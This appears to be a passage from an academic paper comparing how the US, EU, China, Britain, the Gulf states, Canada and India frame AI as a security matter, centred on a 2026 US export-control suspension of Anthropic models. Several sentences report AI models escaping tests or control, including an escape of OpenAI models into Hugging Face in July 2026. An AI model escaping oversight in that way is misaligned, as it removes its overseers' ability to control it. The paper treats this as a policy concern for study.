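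Anthropic disputed the facts of this case but not the principle that governments should have such a power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for compulsory testing by outside experts two days before the letter arrived. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the attack code that had caused the alarm. If that result holds, a foreign adversary could get elsewhere anything that suspending Fable 5 kept from it.

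The company ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. But officials published no analysis with the order that outsiders could compare with the tests. Kessler told the House committee that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the order must have been based on something other than CAISI's opinion of the safeguards, such as concern about the underlying model. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, pointed out that the American and British governments had also reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

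Restricting foreigners was an odd response even to the danger the government described. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and the person best able to fix it might have been a foreign engineer at Anthropic. The shutdown also took a defensive tool away from people who protect computer systems. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it an "own goal". Rasser argues that the government needed to follow a fair procedure even if its technical case was sound, and proposes a review agency, set up by law, that could order something less drastic than a global shutdown.

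### A security claim without a public audience

Some parts of securitisation theory fit the episode well. Lutnick was the securitising actor, and his department had the authority to restrict exports. The referent object was US national security. The framing was threat-based because he cited rules on foreign military intelligence, which attributed the danger to an adversary. He did not explain what the adversary might do with the models.

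He also avoided several usual procedures. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter did not need their formal approval. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had also skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when access could resume.

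The legal tool was nonetheless routine. The Commerce Department had sent many such letters before, though this one affected an exceptional number of people. Basaran similarly found that a measure that looked exceptional in airport waiting zones rested on ordinary law.

The audience is much harder to identify. The public learned of the order from Anthropic after it had taken effect, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Anthropic obeyed but publicly disagreed, and compliance under threat of prosecution is not what Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde meant by acceptance. Congress had approved the underlying power in 2018, before such models existed. A few officials presumably agreed with Lutnick beforehand, but it is unclear how many did and on what evidence.

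If Congress's 2018 vote counts as the audience's acceptance, securitisation succeeded before anyone had made a claim about Fable 5. Any later use of a security statute would then automatically count as a successful securitisation, and acceptance could not explain why the government acted in June rather than May. If the audience must accept the particular claim, the government took an exceptional measure without completing a securitisation. Wæver's earlier account fits better because it centres on a state representative who claims a special right to act. Bigo's emphasis on the routines of security officials also fits, since an export-control bureau used the instrument it knew.

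One audience, a federal court, did examine the government's security claim in an earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February and March 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 27 August, held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The judge found that the government's entire rationale was contained in a four-page memorandum, and that officials had shown no urgency that justified acting before the company could respond.

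The ruling does not cover the June directive, which had a more plausible legal basis. But the ruling has encouraged suspicion about the directive's motive, as has Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of the export order. The same court had blocked the earlier measures with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, about four weeks after the first of them. The June directive lasted only 18 days, and a government can impose and lift an emergency measure that short before a court or Congress has acted on it.

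### Access by nationality

American policy in 2022 and 2023 had largely concerned the use of AI in fields such as health, finance and employment, though President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, also required reports on large models. The June letter covered access to two named models. Whether that access was legal depended on the user's nationality or location, regardless of what they wanted to use the models for.

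Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to provide Fable 5 to a French engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, but not to her American colleague or a French colleague with permanent US residence. If the American logged in from Paris, the company would apparently have needed a licence for that too, because the requirement also covered any destination abroad.

A product regulator would more naturally have ordered Anthropic to repair Fable's safeguards, since the alleged fault was in the product. Export officials work with destinations, foreign persons and licences, so they treated a fault that any user could exploit as a question of who the user was. This is good evidence for the idea, drawn from Foucault's dispositif, that existing instruments help to determine what is regulated. Who loses access also depends heavily on which export law is chosen. China's draft controls of October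 would restrict sending weights abroad but still let foreigners use a Chinese chatbot online, whereas the American letter stopped foreigners from using the two Anthropic models even though the weights stayed where they were.

### The RUSI analysis

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, interprets the order and the letter together as a securitisation of access. Hurel accepts that advanced models matter for national security, but objects that a few people are deciding who may use them, by criteria that outsiders cannot see. She contrasts the classified American threshold with the published powers of the EU's AI Office to request information and evaluate models.

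The first is fragmentation. Each developer sets its own levels of access for security researchers and governments, and there is no shared definition of "trusted partner" or of adequate access for an evaluator. This began well before 2026. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Hurel regards the restrictions on Mythos as a continuation of that practice, with government access now added.

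Hurel also warns of exclusion. Users in allied countries learned in June that they could lose a model overnight, which gives their governments a reason to develop their own models or adopt open ones, many of them Chinese. She cites the EU's sovereignty plans, a British project involving the defence company BAE Systems, and regional models in Latin America and Southeast Asia. Some of these projects started before the suspension, so they are better evidence of an existing worry than of the suspension's effects. The White House's request in September that American companies withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute supports her warning more directly.

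Her third concern is capture, where governments come to shape what a company offers. A developer that negotiates alone has little leverage, especially if the government has just called it a security risk, and giving officials early access may bring lucrative contracts. Anthropic's promises at the end of June fit this description. But they may also have been good policy, and the company had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, so the suspension cannot explain all of them. Rasser worries about companies influencing government, because an unverified complaint from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, apparently led the government to shut down a commercial model.

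Hurel recommends published criteria for reviews and common definitions of access. These would be adapted from ordinary information security principles, such as giving each person only the access a task requires, and only for as long as necessary. By that standard, she asks whether 30 days is how long a cyber review takes or just the period that officials and companies could agree on.

### An unpublished framework and a public accord

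The administration had until early August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August officials presented it to selected companies and said they would not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but does not clearly define either term. During a 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would share the review, with no single agency in charge.

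The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is hard to justify if the concern is misuse, but it makes more sense if the aim is to control access, because the company and the government can restrict access only to closed models.

Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to take part. Others complained that they could not decide whether to volunteer for a review whose terms they did not know. Semafor quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than Biden's policy. Kessler had given that view some support in July, when a congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their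 models. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the White House to release the text so that Congress could use it in drafting a law.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president posted online. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, developers agreed to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, including any attempt to break into other systems. An internal team is to check these controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

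Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they must apply. At the same meeting, Amodei cautioned that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

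Between June and September, the administration had therefore dealt with the same companies through four measures, each with a different object.

| Measure | What it applies to | Who decides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Models above a cyber threshold | The NSA director | Public order with a classified threshold; voluntary for developers |
| Export-control letter, June | Foreign access to two named models | The Commerce Secretary | Private letter; compulsory |
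| Framework, August | Closed, state-of-the-art models with security risks | Several officials | Unpublished; voluntary |
| Accord, September | Developers' internal controls | Company boards and outside auditors | Published; voluntary |

Guo and Zhang's market-liberal logic fits the accord and perhaps the voluntary reviews, but it cannot easily explain the letter. A single security logic also does not explain why the same administration left so much to company boards three months later. The choice of tool seems to have depended on which officials were acting and how urgent they thought the problem was.

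### The Super Intelligence Force and Trump's scepticism

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. This makes a security official the coordinator of AI policy, which Morsut and Rhinard would count as a sign of a threat-based approach. The force's membership is more mixed, however. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, but also the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, and the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days to produce a study of AI's risks, its opportunities and the federal government's role. If that period began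 with the announcement, the study is due in early February 2027.

Clayton explained his task more in terms of foreign rivals than unsafe models. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that being first would make them easier to deal with. The force could therefore favour faster development while still describing AI as a security problem.

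Trump's statements are a reason to doubt that the government has securitised AI in general. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

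These statements are compatible with the June letter if the referent object is the nation. Trump rejects the claim that AI threatens humanity, which might require countries to slow down together, but accepts that a rival's use of AI could threaten the United States. One would expect this from Sears's argument that great powers tend to turn dangers to humanity into questions of national survival. It is harder to reconcile an existential threat with how quickly the government lifted the controls. Lutnick restored Fable 5 to users worldwide after Anthropic blocked one technique and promised closer cooperation, although the company still expected people to find others. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, gave a less theoretical explanation in CyberScoop, describing the administration's record as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

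Congress has since begun considering who should hold this power. *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance* (Kristoffersen and Fidler 2026) warns that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for arguing about hard policy choices, and describes several competing bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security slow or halt frontier models. The FRONTIER Act would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors, because its sponsors do not want AI governance "buried inside the national security apparatus". This might be an attempt at desecuritisation in Wæver's sense, although the Commerce Department also sent the June letter.

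## Gulf states, Canada and India: framings outside the three largest regimes

Guo and Zhang compared only the EU, the United States and China. If their argument holds, countries with other kinds of institutions should produce further objects of regulation. The Gulf monarchies, Canada and India are a reasonable test because their political systems have little in common and they all rely on foreign companies for much of their computing hardware.

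### Surveillance as everyday administration in the Gulf

*Securitising AI* (Seloom, 2025) examines national strategies, surveillance systems and the running of mega-events in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. In this account, AI gives the three governments a story about modernisation that helps justify their rule. It also gives them tools of control, such as predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which they run with private companies. Seloom calls the outcome "routine exceptionality" because exceptional measures become part of everyday administration.

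This could happen through a large sports tournament, for example. A government installs face-recognition cameras around the stadiums, and few people object to extra security for a month of crowds. The cameras stay after the tournament, the transport authority connects them to its ticket gates, and the police get access to the recordings, all without a minister announcing an emergency. Qatar hosted the men's football World Cup in 2022, and Saudi Arabia is due to host it in 2034.

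The most concrete evidence on city administration comes from the UAE. *The Gulf's Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, by the human rights advocacy group ECDHR, describes a network of cameras, biometric systems and predictive analytics there. It also reports that the Emirati government wants to be the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. AI Now Institute's *Beyond Techwashing* treats the country's AI industrial policy as a security regime, although the programmes it covers include disease prediction and autonomous transport in Dubai. Officials can use the same camera to time traffic lights and to follow a critic of the government, so the rules on who may search the recordings are more informative than a list of installed systems.

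More of the evidence on Saudi Arabia concerns industry. In 2025 the kingdom launched Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that Humain stresses independence from American and Chinese AI, while Huawei's cloud business supports the government's own computing. The UAE has moved closer to the United States and agreed to host the first foreign site of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. These ties support Seloom's point that foreign suppliers and chokepoints outside the region shape Gulf security policy, an influence that an explanation based only on national institutions would miss.

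AI is mostly used for protection in these cases, as it is at Europe's borders, so Seloom's study is stronger evidence about security policy that uses AI than about fear of AI itself.

"Routine exceptionality" is also hard to reconcile with the definition of an exceptional measure, since a measure officials apply every day has become the usual rule. Bigo's focus on routine accounts for this better than the 1998 framework. An analyst would still need a baseline, such as an earlier law that required a warrant for a search the police now make automatically. Such baselines may be rare where rulers can legislate by decree.

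The Gulf states have few binding rules on AI itself. *AI Governance in the GCC States*, which compares strategies and related policies from all six Gulf Cooperation Council members between 2018 and 2024, found a "soft regulation" approach that relies on ethical principles. Saudi Arabia's principles sort AI systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does, according to a College of Europe brief. The EU's high-risk label will carry legal duties, but Saudi Arabia's principles do not by themselves let officials withdraw a tool from sale.

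Guo and Zhang's claim that the same words can trigger different procedures holds up well here. Their three objects of regulation fit less well, because Gulf governments, which Seloom describes as using AI to govern people, have put few binding rules on AI as a product, a system or infrastructure.

### Canada's security language and industrial budget

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists trust, opportunity and sovereignty as the strategy's guiding principles and warns that slow adoption could leave critical parts of the country's AI industry under foreign control.

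Eom (2026), a researcher at the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, objected in *AI for All, Security for Whom?* that the strategy uses the language of security to justify a plan for economic growth. Eom found no body responsible for coordinating AI-related national security across the strategy's six pillars, and no framework for responding to a major AI incident.

The sums attached to new commitments in the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* total C$2.36 billion, close to the $2.3 billion that Riehl (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*.

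| New commitment | C$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for small and medium-sized companies | 700 | 30% |
| Growth fund for Canadian technology companies | 500 | 21% |
| Adoption and commercialisation through regional agencies | 500 | 21% |
| Health projects and health data | 400 | 17% |
| Commercialisation at the national AI institutes | 130 | 6% |
| Digital skills for schoolchildren, and AI for creative workers | 80 | 3% |
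| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2% |

The table leaves out money from earlier budgets and existing programmes, including more than C$2 billion for computing capacity. About 78% of the new money pays for companies' computing, capital, AI adoption and commercialisation. The fund for companies' computing is 14 times as large as the safety institute's funding increase.

Eom is right about the budget but understates how much the strategy says about security. According to Eom, it mentions the link to defence in only one sentence, on investment in technology with both civilian and military uses. The strategy also warns that dependence on foreign models could give others leverage over Canada in defence, and it mentions joint work with Britain on defence AI. It promises to work with developers of frontier models against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems", and with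 intelligence agencies on cyber defence. It gives no sum for any of this work.

A budget is an incomplete measure, though, because a law can impose heavy duties on companies at little public cost. Canada plans new privacy and online safety laws, which would cover personal data and services such as chatbots, but Riehl found few details of the privacy rules. A certification programme would help people identify trustworthy products. The safety institute would evaluate models, but the strategy gives it no power to keep one off the market.

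Industrial spending could also be the right security measure if the threat is dependence. The strategy calls for infrastructure that cannot be withdrawn "at the discretion of a foreign government". Eight days after its publication, the US government's letter to Anthropic cut Canadians off from two American models. A Canadian company with its own model and data centre would have been less exposed.

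But the strategy weighs control against investment and does not treat sovereignty as a matter of survival that overrides other aims, which is closer to normal politics than its language suggests. It welcomes foreign-owned data centres where they benefit Canadians, and it lists UAE sovereign wealth investment in Canadian data infrastructure among its partnerships. Eom observes that it uses "sovereignty" both for attracting capital and for keeping foreign jurisdictions out, and does not distinguish dependence on an ally from dependence on an adversary.

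The Canadian government also gives safety an economic purpose in the strategy, arguing that people will not use technology they consider dangerous. It wants to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, but Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a survey the strategy cites.

The strategy also reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, so a politician who wanted to securitise AI would have a large potential audience. Carney's government instead sees this unease as one obstacle to adoption and proposes training, clearer information and safeguards. Public fear has not led to exceptional measures, perhaps because the government needs the consent of a different audience, or because people who agree with a survey statement do not necessarily want emergency powers.

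Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer* reported a different objection from Canada's largest public-sector union, which thought the strategy did too little to protect workers affected by automation. Eom's proposed security body would not address that objection.

### India: safety as a condition for adoption

India's electronics and IT ministry released its AI governance guidelines on 5 November 2025. LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) described them as very different from a draft published that January. The guidelines' seven principles, or "sutras", include "Innovation over Restraint". The Press Information Bureau (2026), the government's information service, presents AI as a catalyst for inclusive growth and for the national goal of a developed India by 2047.

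The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) justify safety work partly on the grounds that people will not use AI they distrust. Canada makes the same argument, although the two countries differ greatly in income and in their AI industries. The Indian guidelines warn that without trust and safety measures, societal and systemic risks might hold back the adoption of AI. India's AI Safety Institute is to carry out research, draft standards and test systems.

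According to the law firm JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), the drafting committee developed the seven principles from a report by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. This gives some support to the idea that existing institutions shape AI policy, but the institution here was a single regulator whose ideas the central government then adopted for the whole economy.

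India's guidelines introduce no product certification, pre-launch filing or compute threshold for models. Binding duties come mainly from existing laws and sector regulators, so they apply largely to how AI is used. For example, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers answers to the Reserve Bank for its lending. Guo and Zhang attribute a similar sector-by-sector approach to the United States, but India's stated aim is development and inclusion, so countries can regulate similar things for different purposes.

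India also made development the theme of the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the final declaration, about three times as many countries as signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Hindustan Times' *US, Russia, China among over 80 nations to sign New Delhi AI* (2026) lists Canada and Saudi Arabia among the signatories.

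The declaration reproduced in Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) has seven themes, including skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency, science and economic growth. The part on "Secure and Trusted AI" says that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important" and recognises voluntary measures led by industry, but it names no adversary or threat to survival. A shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI is also voluntary.

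Under Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's framework, most of this is normal politics. The signatories want the benefits of AI to reach more people and treat security as one requirement among several. The large number of signatures is weak evidence of agreement on safety, because the declaration lets each government keep its own rules.

Indian policy also includes some security framing. In November 2026, India, the United States and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) set the agreement in the context of competition with China. Within about a year, the Indian government had therefore treated AI use as a development issue and the supply of the underlying technology as a security issue.

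### Fifty-six strategies in four groups

In *How countries write their AI futures*, published in the *LSE Business Review*, Elise Antoine and Adam Chalmers analysed the most recent flagship strategies of 56 countries using x.Machina, a platform they co-founded. They scored each document on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate.

The article describes the scoring as "text-based rather than keyword-based", so two strategies can score alike while using different words. It does not name the model or formula, or say whether people checked the results. Readers therefore cannot tell how the scoring would handle a strategy that discusses regulation at length in order to oppose it.

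A clustering procedure then grouped countries with similar scores across all eight themes.

| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Mexico |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Argentina |
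| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | UAE, Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi |

EU members are spread across all four of these clusters, and India and Japan share one with China, so none of the clusters looks like an American, European or Chinese bloc. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the familiar three models mix up how a government wants to regulate AI with what it wants AI to achieve.

They also place each country on two scales. The first measures the balance between ethics and regulation and growth and innovation. The second measures practical delivery by adding together growth, innovation, public services and data. Growth and innovation count in both, so the scales are not independent. China and Scotland score almost the same on the delivery scale, but readers can infer little from this about what a company must do in either place.

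None of the eight themes covers safety or security, so the analysis cannot show whether a government has securitised AI. Saudi Arabia shares a cluster with Germany, although Seloom describes the kingdom as using AI for surveillance and regime survival. The UAE belongs to a group whose strategies engage only lightly with any of the themes. Public strategies seem to be poor guides to routine exceptionality, which depends on what police and administrators do.

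They are also poor guides to binding rules. France and Italy are in different clusters, but a company selling a CV-screening tool faces the same EU AI Act in both. Antoine and Chalmers recommend their two scales as a more reliable way to compare countries than the three-model story. They may be right about priorities, but anyone who wants to know what is regulated still has to read the law.

A second research team reached partly opposite results. As its leader explains in El Financiero's *La gobernanza global de la IA en la sombra*, the team applied topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to strategies from more than 70 countries and several international organisations. EU members did cluster in that study, around a balance between competitiveness and ethical concerns, but neither the United States nor China clustered with any other country.

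Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Antoine and Chalmers assign each country to one cluster, whereas the topic model can place a country in several groups. For example, Spain appears with both the EU and Latin America, and Sweden shares one topic with the EU and another with Finland. Until someone applies both methods to the same documents, neither set of groupings is firm evidence of which countries have similar views.

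Both studies are nonetheless evidence against assigning each state a single logic. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 AI Action Plan to place the United States on the map, and they say its legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it elsewhere. Guo and Zhang's American results have the same weakness, because they seem to rest largely on one white paper. Guo and Zhang could reasonably answer that a logic lies in institutions and procedures, which outlast any one document, but then word counts could no longer be the main evidence for it.

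## What the cases share, where they differ and which explanation fits

The table below compares the cases on the same five questions. It is based on laws, orders and official decisions where they exist, because published strategies are a poor guide to binding rules.

| Case | What the government protects | From what | Who makes the claim; whose agreement counts | Measure | What the rule attaches to |
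|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Health, safety, fundamental rights, the internal market | Faulty or biased systems; for the largest models, also weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Commission; Parliament and member states | Ordinary law on testing, documents and reports | Product and model |
| China's generative-AI measures, 2023 | Political security, social stability, users' rights | Harmful or false content | CAC and six other bodies; no separate audience visible | Assessment and filing before launch | Public-facing service |
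| China's draft export rules, 2026 | National security and probably industrial advantage | Misuse by "non-state actors"; loss of technology | Commerce and science ministries; no separate audience visible | Bans and licences, not yet final | Transfer of model technology abroad |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | National security, the economy, public health, consumers | Misuse or failure of large models; foreign hackers | President; Congress, through older statutes | Reporting duty, ended in 2025 | Model, computing cluster, cloud customer |
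| US letter to Anthropic, 2026 | National security | Foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary; Congress, through older statutes | Immediate licence requirement, lifted after 18 days | Access to two named models |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 | Citizens, institutions, way of life | Criminals and hostile users; loss of control | Technology secretary; nobody else | New name and priorities | Nothing; it tests models |
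| US testing centre (CAISI), 2025 | National security, American dominance | Adversaries' models, cyberattacks, weapons, foreign regulation | Commerce Secretary; nobody else | New name and mandate | Nothing; it tests models |
| Gulf states | The rulers' position, modernisation | Crime and dissent | Rulers; little independent consent | Surveillance that becomes routine | Mostly people, through surveillance |
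| Canada's strategy, 2026 | Sovereignty, growth, public trust | Foreign control | Prime minister; Parliament, for the money | Mostly spending | Little so far |
| India's guidelines, 2025 | Development and inclusion | Distrust and misuse that slow adoption | IT ministry; industry, which complies voluntarily | Guidelines and existing law | Use, through sector regulators |

No case in the table clearly has all three elements that the 1998 framework requires: a threat to survival, an audience that accepts it and emergency action. In the EU, the legislature consented but the measures were ordinary, while the American letter was an exceptional measure with no identifiable audience. Canada's strategy uses the language of security mostly for industrial spending. Guo and Zhang's starting assumption that the three largest powers have all securitised AI therefore holds, at best, only under the wider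 definition, which includes risk-based framing.

The column on measures describes legal form, which can understate the pressure on companies. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found no binding law on general-purpose AI in Japan, but a Japanese interviewee told them that companies read a ministry's guidance as an order. In the UAE, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI.

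### Does security framing leave fewer people in charge?

The United States in 2026 is the best evidence that it does. One cabinet member imposed the June suspension by private letter, and the director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for review. Officials also kept the August framework unpublished and told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

The EU's rules for the largest models deal with many of the same dangers, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, but Parliament and the member states adopted them. The Commission has published its procedure for evaluating a model, and a panel of independent scientists can raise an alert. In Britain, the institute published a full research agenda three months after its name changed to include "security". China and the Gulf are poor tests because a few officials already made most of these decisions.

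The American case seems to differ in the legal power available. Congress had delegated export controls to the Commerce Department years earlier, so Lutnick could act alone, whereas the European Commission had to get new powers through legislation. Biden also acted without a new vote in 2023, and he used much calmer language. Describing something as a threat may make officials more willing to use such a power, but only if they already have it.

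### Adversaries, accidents and bias

Bias became less prominent at both renamed institutes, but in the American programme the decline began under Biden, before the renaming, so the new name cannot be the only cause.

Loss of control doesn't fit the idea that security framing favours harms caused by an adversary. A model can escape from a test without a hostile user, yet the British institute gave loss of control more attention after its renaming. The EU also kept rights and weapons on the same list of risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. China's chatbot tests cover discrimination as well as subversion.

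Rules also focus on human misuse in places where security framing is weak. In the 20 jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Many of these prohibitions are in criminal, electoral or online-safety law, which has always dealt with conduct.

Severity does not explain the British choices either, because the institute also added fraud. The departments it worked with may explain them better. A Home Office team is familiar with fraud, and a cybersecurity agency with escaped AI agents, but equality or employment regulators normally handle biased hiring tools. This fits Bigo's emphasis on the routines of security professionals, though two institutes are a small sample.

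### From uses to models, and from models to access

Rules on models and rules on access have different histories. The EU added models to its draft law in 2023, and Biden's order required reports on them the same year. South Korea's AI law also uses a compute threshold. These governments mostly used risk-based framing. They also had a practical reason to look at the model, because a general-purpose model has no single use for officials to assess.

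Access rules are more closely associated with threat-based framing, and this is the most consistent pattern in the table. Lutnick's letter, China's draft export controls and Biden's proposal for identity checks on foreign cloud customers all cited hostile actors. A government focused on adversaries has reason to regulate who receives a model, because a licence might keep the model from a hostile government and a safety test cannot.

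This explanation still has exceptions. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model in April 2026, both without a government order. British ministers spoke of hostile users but created no access rule. The Chinese draft lets foreigners use a Chinese chatbot online, which is odd if the main concern is who benefits from the model's abilities. All the government measures come from two countries, both of which have leading AI developers.

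Rules on uses and services also remain. Schwab and colleagues count 12 binding provisions on general-purpose AI in Britain, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the company that provides the model. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, over sexual images produced with its AI tool Grok. The investigation targeted a service, although the EU's AI Act covers products and models.

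### Rivalry, elections, developers and new capabilities

Great-power rivalry explains why the United States and China worry about who has access. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that strategic competition makes audiences receptive to security claims about commercial AI, and cites American export controls on chips, limits on Chinese investment and visa restrictions. But rivalry has been fairly constant, so it explains little about timing. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) point out that chip export controls on China began under Trump in 2020 and that Biden's Commerce Department expanded them four times. Rivalry with China also cannot easily explain why Lutnick's letter cut off British and Canadian users.

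*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes an economic version of this argument. It argues that the United States has no settled definition of "AI weaponization", so officials can easily change compute thresholds as domestic priorities shift, and security policy becomes a contest over industrial competitiveness. It adds that an adversary could build a dangerous specialised system with ordinary hardware and stay below any threshold. The economic argument fits China's draft export controls, which are in the same proposal as controls on solar technology. It fits the June letter less well, because the letter hurt a leading American company and its customers.

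A change of government explains the American reversal of January 2025 well. Trump revoked Biden's order within days of taking office, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes the replacement, Executive Order 14179, as an explicit shift towards competitiveness and innovation. But Trump was still president when his officials moved from deregulation to an export-control letter, and China's leadership did not change while its ministries extended their attention from chatbots to model weights. In Britain, a new government took office in July 2024, seven months before the renaming, so elections may have mattered more there.

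Having domestic developers seems to matter for access, since a government cannot withhold a model that its own companies do not have. It matters less for rules on models. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that they judge to host no frontier developer. The EU and South Korea still define the models they regulate partly by a property of the model itself, with a numerical threshold. But they are exceptions, and half of the 20 have no binding provision on general-purpose AI in force.

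Because the sample leaves out the United States and China, it cannot show how governments with frontier developers behave differently. Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations to separate countries with frontier developers from those without. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use about a fifth of that, so on compute alone China might belong in the sample. A government's control over valuable models probably matters more than whether those models exceed a compute threshold.

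New capabilities best explain when governments acted. ChatGPT came before the Chinese measures, the EU's rules for models and Biden's order, and Mythos came before the White House's interest in testing models before release. The escape of OpenAI's models into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026 is particularly useful evidence because several governments faced the same event. Soares reported that American lawmakers were proposing powers to suspend or shut down a model. The European Commission requested documents under the AI Act, and British ministers later announced changes to a cybersecurity bill.

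Each government therefore responded to the same event with a different instrument. New capabilities can explain why officials acted that summer, but not why Brussels asked for files while members of Congress wanted a switch. They also don't explain the speed of the response. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained at the end of July that Europe had met the incident with "silence".

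### The American shift between 2023 and 2026

Institutional logics should explain policy best where it changes slowly, so the United States is their hardest test. In less than three years, the federal government required reports on large models, revoked that requirement, and then introduced voluntary reviews and a nationality-based ban on access. The export-control statute and the bureau that applies it were in place throughout. A single national logic broad enough to fit all these changes would fit almost any other policy too, so it would explain very little.

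The theory works better when applied to agencies rather than countries. Someone who knew in May 2026 that the export-control bureau would handle the next alarm could have predicted a response focused on licences, destinations and foreign persons. If NIST had been in charge, they would have expected a test or a guideline. But these predictions require knowing which agency will act, and in this case that seems to have depended on urgency and on who heard Amazon's complaint.

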